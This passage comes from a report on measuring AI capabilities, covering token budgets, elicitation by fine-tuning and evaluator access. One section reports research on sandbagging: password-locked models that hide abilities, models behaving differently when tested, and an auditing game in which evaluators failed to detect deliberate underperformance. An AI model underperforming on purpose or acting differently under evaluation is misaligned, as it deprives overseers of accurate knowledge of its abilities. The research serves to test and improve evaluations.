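The table gives the average gain from increasing the compute budget from the usual published level to the largest one tested. Where published budgets vary, the baseline is the highest of them.

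| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

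Compute can matter on the two software benchmarks even though the gains there are small, because their usual budgets can already be large. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it covers only 12 tasks, each worth more than 8 percentage points.

The two cybersecurity benchmarks had the largest budgets. One consists of 71 self-contained tasks in which the model must find a hidden piece of text, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models tested on it were still improving at that limit. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Three of five models were still improving on it at 100 million tokens. However, McFadyen and colleagues used a low threshold for "still improving". A gain of 0.3 points from the last doubling of the budget would meet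 it.

On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. They had no tools and no way to check a medical answer, so further work may not have helped much. McFadyen and colleagues accept that the scaffold or the grading could also explain the result, so a model that could look things up might still benefit from a larger budget.

Newer models generally got more out of large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. They also needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve on four of the six benchmarks compared, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

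### What feedback and fresh attempts added

Letting a model submit more than one answer raised success on all five main benchmarks, with gains ranging from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback made a large difference only on Humanity's Last Exam, where the gain was 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gain was 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no significant effect on whether a model eventually succeeded.

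McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten attempts with a tenth of the budget each. The figures are average success rates, in per cent, at the largest budget.

| Benchmark | One attempt | At least one of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1 | 78.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7 | 60.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 |
| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 |

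The right-hand column applies only when someone can recognise a success. That is plausible for software with good tests, but the largest gains are on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where users usually have no way to check the answers.

Grading errors may also have inflated the HealthBench gain. GPT-4o mini graded the answers on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.38 counted as a success. The differences between its scores and those of two stronger models had a standard deviation of 0.24. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out. They do in an average, but picking the best of ten answers selects for errors that raise the score, much as picking the best of many modes does. If an answer deserves 0.2 and the errors are independent and normally distributed, it will score above 0.38 about 23% of the time. At least one of ten such answers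 will score above 0.38 about 92% of the time. The real effect is probably smaller, because the errors clustered on particular questions.

Ten attempts did better than a single attempt only once each had enough tokens to make progress. This took a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam and at least 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models also gained less from fresh attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones.

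### Why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first

A task that takes a person longer usually takes a model more tokens. AISI compared the two for 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks, using the fewest tokens with which any model had solved each task. The relationship is roughly

tokens = c × h^a,

where h is the time a skilled person needs, c is a constant and a is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

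Suppose *a* is 1 and a model needs 1 million tokens for each hour a task would take a human. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the model can finish tasks of up to two and a half hours. It will fail every ten-hour task, however capable it is, because it runs out of tokens a quarter of the way through. Raising the budget to 10 million makes the ten-hour tasks possible but doesn't change the results on one-hour tasks. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, and AISI has tested it only in software and cybersecurity.

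This pattern helps explain why scores can rise smoothly with the budget, since each increase lets models solve a few more long tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. Around 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

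A larger token budget also improves results on The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber attack scenario that would take a human expert about 20 hours by AISI's latest estimate. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Increasing the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the best run completed 22 steps. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. No model has completed the scenario with a budget below 30 million tokens.

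AISI has since built harder simulations. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved the hardest one in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI had turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for this test.

### From a 2-hour horizon to a 14-hour one

AISI estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the curve crosses 80%. It normally allows models 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time, and acknowledges that this limit understates what they can do.

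For its July analysis, AISI re-estimated the horizons with a budget of 50 million tokens. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the most capable models' horizons rose from about 2 hours to about 14. The budget grew 20-fold, while the leading horizon grew about 7-fold. If models failed only because they ran out of tokens, and the tokens a task needs grew in proportion to its length, the horizon would also have grown 20-fold. The models probably also failed some long tasks for reasons that more tokens couldn't fix.

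The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the direction of the change. It exceeds the longest task AISI tested, which takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI had earlier said that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high to calculate a horizon. The July estimate relies on a statistical method that keeps the fitted curve from becoming too extreme.

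The budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. If the horizon doubles every D months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D).

If the horizon has a doubling time of D, its growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and a line 60% steeper means a doubling time of D/1.6. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget than with the smaller one. It estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months with 2.5 million tokens, which would become 2.9 months with the steeper trend. Over a year, the horizon would then grow about 17-fold instead of 6-fold. This is only an illustration, because AISI calculated the 4.7 months over a longer period. But it shows that forecasts from small-budget tests may underestimate both what current models can do and how quickly the next ones will improve.

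### What the extra compute costs

Large budgets are expensive mainly because evaluators have to run many tasks several times. In AISI's tests with Irregular, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. A government institute can afford that, but if each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, each further gain costs twice as much as the one before.

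Irregular suggests reporting the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget is so small that almost no attempt succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget that minimizes it is sensible for someone who wants successes at the lowest cost, but an evaluator measuring the most a model can do needs a larger one.

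Larger budgets seem to help some models much more than others. FrontierML, a benchmark of 21 long machine-learning tasks that Induction Labs published in October 2026, gives agents $10, $50 or $200 for compute and data. According to EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.4, 52.4 and 58.8 at the three budgets, a gain of about 3 points each time the budget doubled. Kimi K3.1 Pro rose from 25.5 with $10 to 29.6 with $200, or about 1 point per doubling. Opus's lead therefore grew from about 20 points at the smallest budget to 29 at the largest.

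Using a better model once can also be cheaper than using a weaker one several times. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 of 60 problems with one answer. With three answers and a choice between them, it solved 52 for about 18 cents per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with a single answer for about 10 cents per problem. At DeepSeek's off-peak price, three DeepSeek answers would have cost slightly less than one from Opus, but Opus would still have been more accurate.

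Comparisons with people also depend on the budget. In its RE-Bench study of AI research tasks, METR found that agents outscored people when both had two hours. People were narrowly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents with 32. The agents in that study are now old, but the point where people overtake agents is still a useful measure. For budgets in money, METR (2026) proposes calling this point the "expenditure horizon", above which people become more cost-effective than agents.

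### When more compute doesn't help

Results from a larger budget can overstate what users will get if the test includes help they won't have, such as feedback on whether each answer is correct. Someone who already knew whether each answer to a Humanity's Last Exam question was correct wouldn't need the model. McFadyen and colleagues consider this feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, as with program tests and formal proofs.

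Their results without feedback are also generous, because any correct answer counts. When they scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro didn't fall, because models that found a correct repair tended to keep it.

Extra work can also lower a model's performance. Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash review its progress after every two steps of office-style tasks in simulated apps. It completed 55 of 160 tasks with the reviews and 78 without them.

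In other cases, extra tokens improve the result very little. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that try to improve another model by training it. When the goal was a higher GSM8K score, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On harder goals, agents kept refining the strategy they had started with, even when the task needed a different one.

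*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case. A team of agents working on a program for graphics chips made its last improvement after 231 million tokens but kept running until it had used 1 billion. The agents repeatedly declared their solutions optimal, and in 98% of the last 1,500 sessions they used no tools. A capability curve would show a plateau, but only for that team and its scaffold. A different scaffold might have got more out of the same model.

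### Comparing models at equal budgets

Even when every model gets the same budget, the size of that budget can affect which one does best. Zhang, Ji and colleagues compared their own agent system with three others on four large software projects. Their system was behind the best rival on all four projects with 175 million tokens, but ahead on all four with 700 million. They ran each system only once per project, so chance may have affected individual results, but it is less likely to explain a reversal on every project.

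The same number of tokens can also cost very different amounts. In Yang and colleagues' study, a million output tokens cost $20 from Claude Opus 5.5 and $1.20 from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A researcher studying how models use long attempts may prefer to match tokens, while a company choosing between the two models would do better to match spending.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they worked 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century for one agent running continuously.

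No ordinary test comes close to this mode. Many attempts are useful here because a computer can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the agents' own judgement. The result shows that the model can solve the problem in some mode, but not how one agent would do with 50 million tokens or how often such a team would succeed on other open problems.

The pass@k formula applies to a team like this only if its members work independently. Agents that share their findings can build on one another's work, but they can also make the same mistakes or duplicate effort. In one run that Zhang, Ji and colleagues examined, two agents added the same feature to the same program and got the same score.

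Their own system is designed to prevent this. One agent, the Advisor, reads a summary of all results so far and gives each of the other agents a different experiment. Every session starts with a fresh context, and the scaffold stores the record of what has worked. With GPT-5.5 in Codex, the system matched the best rival's final result on a program-optimisation task with 93% fewer tokens, so how agents are organised can matter as much as how many tokens they have. The Advisor used less than 0.6% of the tokens.

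Human input is also part of the mode. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the agents did start from someone else's idea, the result would be weaker evidence of what they could find without it.

### AISI's proposals for reporting

McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report scores over a range of budgets and to state the other rules that affected the result, such as how many answers a model could submit and whether it received feedback. Comparisons between generations of models should use the same rules and the same wide range of budgets. Where possible, evaluators should say whether a gain comes from solving new tasks, solving the same tasks more reliably or using fewer tokens.

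Many published results don't report even the basic limits. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including research papers, leaderboards and company announcements. Of these, 42 omitted the token budget, 47 the time limit and 57 the limit on the number of turns.

An evaluator can use the records of long runs to see what each attempt had achieved at every smaller budget, so plotting a full curve takes almost no extra compute. This assumes that a model would work the same way under a tighter limit. A model told that it had few tokens left might submit an answer sooner, so the curve may be slightly too low at small budgets.

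The right side of the curve takes the most compute to measure, and AISI is looking for ways to estimate it from smaller runs. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which more compute stops helping a model solve new tasks. Suppose a model scores 30% with 5 million tokens and 35% with 10 million. With 50 million, it will score about 47% if each doubling keeps adding 5 points, but only 40% if the curve flattens at 20 million. Evaluators would need at least some runs at the full budget to know which forecast is right.

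## Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or adds one

Suppose a language model solves 10% of a set of programming tasks when evaluators prompt it, and 60% after they train it further on a few worked solutions. Either the model could already do most of these tasks and the training got it to do so, or the training supplied something it lacked. The two scores don't show which happened, because a bad prompt, a refusal or a lack of knowledge could each lead to a score of 10%.

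People who hold any of the four views on testing have to decide whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or adds one. Someone who tests every model in the same mode could give them all the same training examples, but if the examples teach the skill, the test partly measures how quickly each model learns. Someone who wants the strongest mode has to decide how much training still counts as elicitation. Someone who tests for real use has to consider whether users, who mostly can't fine-tune a product, might still get the same ability out of it with an unusual prompt. Someone who ties every capability to a mode has to decide whether the score after training describes the original model or a new one.

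### Models that need a password

Nobody knows everything an ordinary model can do, so researchers can't check whether an elicitation method has found all of its abilities. They get around this by building a model with a known hidden ability. A password-locked model performs well only when the prompt contains a particular password, and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. Researchers measure its score with the password, then see how much of that score an elicitation method recovers without it. *Password-locked models*, a post from Redwood Research, gives two reasons for studying such models: to see how well evaluations work on models that "aren't trying", and to learn how well an organisation could hide what its models can do.

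Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced password locking in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. For programming, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on problems paired with good solutions when the password was present and with poor solutions from Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, when it was absent. They built similar locks for competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

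They then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without using the password. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less information than a page of working. Demonstrations from the weaker Llama 7B often left the model well short of its score with the password, however many the researchers used. This is a problem for testing abilities beyond those of human experts, because no one can write good demonstrations of such abilities.

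When nobody can write good answers but a program can recognise them, evaluators can use reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training makes its successful answers more likely. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes, but worked much less well in mathematics. The locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so weak at the subject that there were hardly any correct answers to reward.

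Unlocking also spread to tasks outside the training examples. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics unlocked the others, and could even unlock abilities locked with a different password. But training on a domain the lock had never covered was not very effective.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compares fine-tuning with prompting and with activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs. It also introduces a harder lock, which disrupts that activity when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from models with either lock, while steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning unlocked the models with the harder lock, so testing on multiple-choice questions alone would have overstated how reliably prompting works.

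### Changing a handful of numbers

An ordinary model has no password that reveals the correct score. Researchers can instead train so few parameters that the training has little room to add an ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and one with all its parameters trained. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95% of the gap. Even these larger numbers are a tiny fraction of a model with billions of parameters.

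Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used reinforcement learning to make even smaller changes. Their method replaces a block of weights W with

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from W, and the random matrices P₁ to Pᵤ stay fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many blocks can share. With 13 of these numbers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy written solutions, reached only 83% with 13 numbers.

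Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each take up 26 bytes, the size of a text file containing only the alphabet. That is far too little to hold the methods of school mathematics, so those methods must already have been in the original weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers.

Part of the gain may come from a low starting score. Morris and colleagues also list another team's score of 88.2% on GSM8K for the untrained model. Measured from that score, training 13 numbers adds less than 4 points. The gains on harder tests are more convincing. The average score across six mathematics benchmarks was 40.3% without training, 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and 55.2% with all 7.6 billion trained, so training 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the improvement from training them all.

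Even a real gain from a tiny update doesn't prove that the model already had the finished ability, because the update may have joined skills that the model had never used together. Similarly, a programmer with one function that sorts a list and another that removes duplicates can combine them in a line of 26 characters. The line is short because the functions already exist, but the program couldn't do the combined job without it.

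The results also differ between model families. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's original training data may have included similar problems. They tested only mathematics, so the same method might need much larger updates in other subjects, such as biology.

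### Counting what a model learned

The number of trained parameters limits how much a model can learn, but it doesn't show how much the model did learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring this in bits. Before the model trains on each example, they record how badly it predicts the correct answer. If it gives that answer a probability p, the loss is −log₂ p bits, so an answer with a probability of 1/32 costs 5 bits. After training, they measure the average loss L on new examples. For n training examples with losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the excess description length is

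EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL.

Suppose the trained model has an average loss of 1 bit. If its loss was 5 bits on the first of 100 training examples and 1 bit on each of the others, the EDL is 104 − 100, or 4 bits. If the loss instead fell steadily from 5 bits to 1 over the 100 examples, the EDL is 300 − 100, or 200 bits. One example was probably enough in the first case to show the model which of its existing abilities to use, while the model in the second case had much more to learn.

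*Bits That Count* applies this measure to several families of models and to tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Eliciting an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

Rapid early improvement can be misleading. If a model doesn't yet use the expected answer format, such as "The answer is 12", its score will rise sharply over the first few examples even if it learns nothing about the subject. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. Fine-tuning that teaches a new ability can also start slowly and then speed up. If a task involves 100 equally common concepts and examples arrive at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to see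 every concept once. An evaluator who stopped after 100 examples might conclude that the model couldn't learn the task.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into one that reasons. If it only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, an evaluator can treat it as a form of elicitation. If it creates new abilities, the score after training may be weak evidence of the original model's abilities.

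*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, one 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

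Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more often but lose some rarer ones. They contrasted it with distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions. A distilled model continued to solve considerably more problems than its base model as the number of attempts grew, so distillation did seem to add ability.

A model given hundreds of attempts at a problem may guess the right answer. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand on the hardest questions that the base model had solved. The model had produced at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25 questions from GSM8K and for 5 of 6 from AIME 2024, a difficult school competition. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is very unlikely.

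In reply, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. This seriously challenges the claim that training narrows what a model can do. But an 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, and although Wen and colleagues checked its reliability by hand, it may have missed subtle errors. Yue and colleagues' checks were more careful but covered very few questions.

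Standard reinforcement learning has trouble with problems that a model never solves, and the formula behind a common version of it shows why. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and attempt i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training strengthens or weakens each attempt in proportion to

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where r̄ is the average reward in the group, σ is the standard deviation and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, then rᵢ and r̄ are both 0, so Aᵢ is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

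Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to extend what models can do by having a teacher provide solutions to 20 problems at the edge of the model's ability before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. The combined method extended the models' abilities, but the teacher's solutions brought in outside knowledge, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can do this alone.

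### New evidence from 2026

Later studies have found both patterns. *What Broke & Why* (2026) repeated the comparison on Qwen3-14B and found that reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points, but the base model solved more problems when each had 64 attempts. *KARL* (2026) trained agents to find and use information, and the trained model's best result in two attempts was better on average than the base model's best in sixteen. However, sixteen attempts may be too few for the base model to catch up, since the base models tested by Yue and colleagues often needed many more.

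The training objective may also matter. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a different objective, and its model solved three AIME 2025 problems that neither the base model nor a conventionally trained version had solved. The base model also assigned the new model's answers a low probability. Yue and colleagues had found the reverse with conventional training, though they tested this on only two problems. The gain of three problems is also small, and more attempts might have reduced it.

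Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, separated two effects that earlier studies tended to mix. They trained three small models either to make their already likely answers more likely or to maximise rewards for correct answers. The first method brought limited gains, while adding rewards for correctness brought much larger ones. Reinforcement learning therefore does more than make likely answers more likely. The rewards add information about which answers are right, but the results don't settle whether the model could have found those answers before training.

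The hardest cases involve combining skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on a number puzzle could solve larger puzzles and ones that combined steps in new ways. *OMEGA* (2025) found much less transfer in mathematics. Models often scored above 69% on separate skills but mostly failed on problems that needed two of them together, and their scores stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to solve longer chains of problems only if their earlier training had included some two-part chains.

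*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or adds one depends on what the base model can do before reinforcement learning. If the model sometimes finds complete solutions, training can make them more reliable. If it has the separate skills but rarely combines them, training can teach the combination only when the model occasionally succeeds by chance. If it lacks one of the skills, it probably needs to learn that skill first.

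Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 53451. The models learned both operations, and some also saw examples that combined them. The table shows the percentage of new combined problems the models solved.

| Model and earlier training | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 64 attempts, before | 64 attempts, after |
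| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B, separate operations only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 100 combinations | 6.4 | 45.2 | 18.0 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 300 combinations | 75.1 | 98.8 | 89.3 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-1B, separate operations only | 0 | 47.6 | 0 | 50.0 |

Both models could carry out each operation perfectly on its own. Qwen learned nothing from reinforcement learning until it had seen some combinations of operations, whereas Gemma improved without seeing any. The difference arose because Gemma had rare successes to learn from. The training records show that before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts.

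Qu's explanation fits most of the conflicting results, but the evidence for it comes from very small models and an artificial task. The other studies also used much smaller models than the current leading ones. Their results support treating reinforcement learning as elicitation when the original model occasionally finds sound solutions. When it never does, a gain could be a new combination of old skills, and an evaluator shouldn't assume that the ability was hidden in the original model.

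### Models that underperform on tests

The models discussed so far failed because of a lock, a poor prompt or a missing skill. A model may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) cites evidence that leading models can behave differently when evaluators test them and can imitate weaker models.

A developer can also cause hidden underperformance, deliberately or by accident. It might deliberately train a model to fail tests of dangerous capabilities. It might also try to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppress it, or train the model to stop refusing openly, after which the model may give poor answers instead.

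Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well evaluators can detect models that underperform. One team prepared five models and used password locks to make two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperform on some tests. The other three were not made to underperform but had odd behaviors meant to cause false alarms. A second team had to identify the underperforming models.

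After 160 hours with prompts, transcripts and measurements of internal activity, the second team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It had flagged all three honest models. Prompts were a poor guide because some of them, including ones unrelated to the task, also improved the honest models' performance. Classifiers trained to detect deception from internal activity identified Cedar, but double negatives also triggered them in other models.

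The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. For each test, it fine-tuned a model on one task that a stronger model had solved. This exposed Cedar. Oak underperformed only on a set of cybersecurity tasks, and the team ran out of time to train it on those. Later analysis showed that a single example would have unlocked Oak as well. The team's final verdicts were right for only two of the five models.

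The remaining problem was that training also improved honest models, one of which gained 10 points on GPQA-Diamond. Such gains may be partly luck, because the team chose the point in training at which each model scored highest on the test. In noughts and crosses, many models went from losing to winning almost every game after one example. Their opponent always played the same way, so the example taught them moves they could repeat to win.

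Oak's results show how fine-tuning can both reveal an ability and add to it. The password raised Oak's score on the cybersecurity tasks by 13 points, but training on one example raised it by about 35. If the password revealed all of Oak's hidden ability, the other 22 points or so were an improvement that a model with nothing hidden might also have made. An evaluator who knew only the 35-point gain would have greatly overestimated the hidden ability.

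Training models not to refuse requests unlocked neither Cedar nor Oak. Fine-tuning on the task itself worked much better here. Evaluators who rely on prompting a helpful-only model may therefore miss abilities the model has.

### From locked models to real ones

A password lock may be easier to break than sandbagging that a model develops on its own, because the locked model follows a simple rule and its developers have recently trained it to do the hidden task well. Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this concern by training small models from scratch with a lock. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models that got the lock later, though the total was still small.

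Redwood Research warns that a model with its own reasons to underperform might also avoid its best strategies during training or sandbag on a single task. Oak already did something like the latter. Its lock covered only one kind of task, so training on other kinds would have missed it.

Real sandbagging could be easier to catch in one respect. A model that decides to underperform may have to work out when and how, and might do so in written reasoning that evaluators can read. Taylor and colleagues built the underperformance into the weights, so their models did not need to reason about it.

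Locked models are most useful for ruling methods out. If a technique can't unlock a model locked with a simple password, evaluators have little reason to trust it on a model whose ability is hidden in a more sophisticated way. Success on a locked model is weaker evidence that the technique will work elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues made both of their sandbagging models from the same Llama model, and neither had a goal that the training threatened.

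### Tests that separate revealing from teaching

Before any training, an evaluator can give the original model many attempts at the task and check the reasoning behind the correct ones. Even a few sound solutions show that the model could already do the task occasionally. If there are none, the evaluator can give the model the first steps of a correct solution and see whether it can finish. Qu calls the result a handoff curve. A model that fails alone but succeeds after being given the first step probably has the later skills but can't work out how to begin.

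The next clue is how much training the model needs. The evaluator can train separate copies on 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 examples and plot the scores. An early jump suggests an existing ability, while slow growth suggests that the training is adding one. This test needs two controls. The first is a copy trained on examples with the right format but poor answers. Greenblatt and colleagues tried something similar, and scores rose slightly on two of four tasks even though the examples came from the weak model. The second is a model known to lack the ability. If it improves just as fast, the task is easy to learn, and an early jump is weak evidence that the ability was already there.

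Suppose a model scores 20% before training, 30% after training on badly answered examples and 65% after training on the same number of well-answered ones. About 10 of the 45 points gained then come from learning the format or from attempting the task at all. The other 35 could still come from hidden ability or new learning.

Transfer to other tasks helps show whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or added one. The test should include tasks whose solutions the model couldn't have taken from the examples, such as noughts and crosses against an opponent that varies its moves. Broad improvement after narrow training suggests that the ability already existed, but doesn't prove it, because in Taylor and colleagues' study, training an honest model on one programming example raised its score on a set of reasoning tasks by 10 points. A model may also underperform on only one kind of task, so a lack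 of transfer doesn't prove that fine-tuning added the ability.

| Test | More likely if the ability was there | More likely if training taught it | What can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many attempts before training | A few sound solutions | None | Lucky answers, or too few attempts |
| Score against number of examples | Early jump, then little change | Slow or delayed growth | Learning the answer format |
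| Tasks outside the training examples | Broad improvement | Improvement on similar tasks only | Underperformance on selected tasks |
| Same training on a model without the ability | Much smaller gain | Similar gain | The other model learns more slowly in general |

The tests may give conflicting results, and in some cases the distinction matters less than how much data and computing the fine-tuning needs. If ten examples and an hour of computing are enough to make a model dangerous, anyone who can fine-tune it can do the same, whether those examples reveal the ability or teach it. Evaluators should report how many examples they used, who wrote them and how much computing the training took. An attacker would find it much harder to get a thousand solutions from expert virologists than ten from a textbook.

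## What the evaluator's access to the model hides

An outside evaluator can fine-tune a model only if the developer allows it or has published the weights. Otherwise, the evaluator tests the model through an app or an API, where the developer's filters may block a question before it reaches the model. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored either 93.18% or 55.56% on GPQA-Diamond, depending on how the evaluator counted the blocked questions.

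### From the public product to the weights

The table lists the levels of access, from the most limited to the deepest.

| Access | What an evaluator can measure | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public product | What an ordinary user gets | Whether a bad answer comes from the model, a filter or the app |
| Developer interface | Scores on large tests, with a chosen scaffold and effort level | Ability in blocked areas, and the effect of the app's own instructions |
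| Version without safeguards | Ability on tasks that the public version refuses | Ability that prompts don't bring out |
| Fine-tuning | How far a few examples raise the score | The internal activity behind an answer |
| Weights | Internal activity, with no filters or unannounced changes | How the developer trained the model |
| Internal records | Training methods, earlier results and the developer's best scaffold | Anything the developer didn't record |

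An evaluator who wants to know what users get should test the public product, because deeper levels of access leave out the product's instructions and filters.

Other companies use a model's developer interface, or API, to build the model into their own software. The API gives evaluators more control than the app but may lack settings they need. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025, the API had no setting for requesting several answers at once. METR's scaffold therefore used more tokens for each action, and METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget until then.

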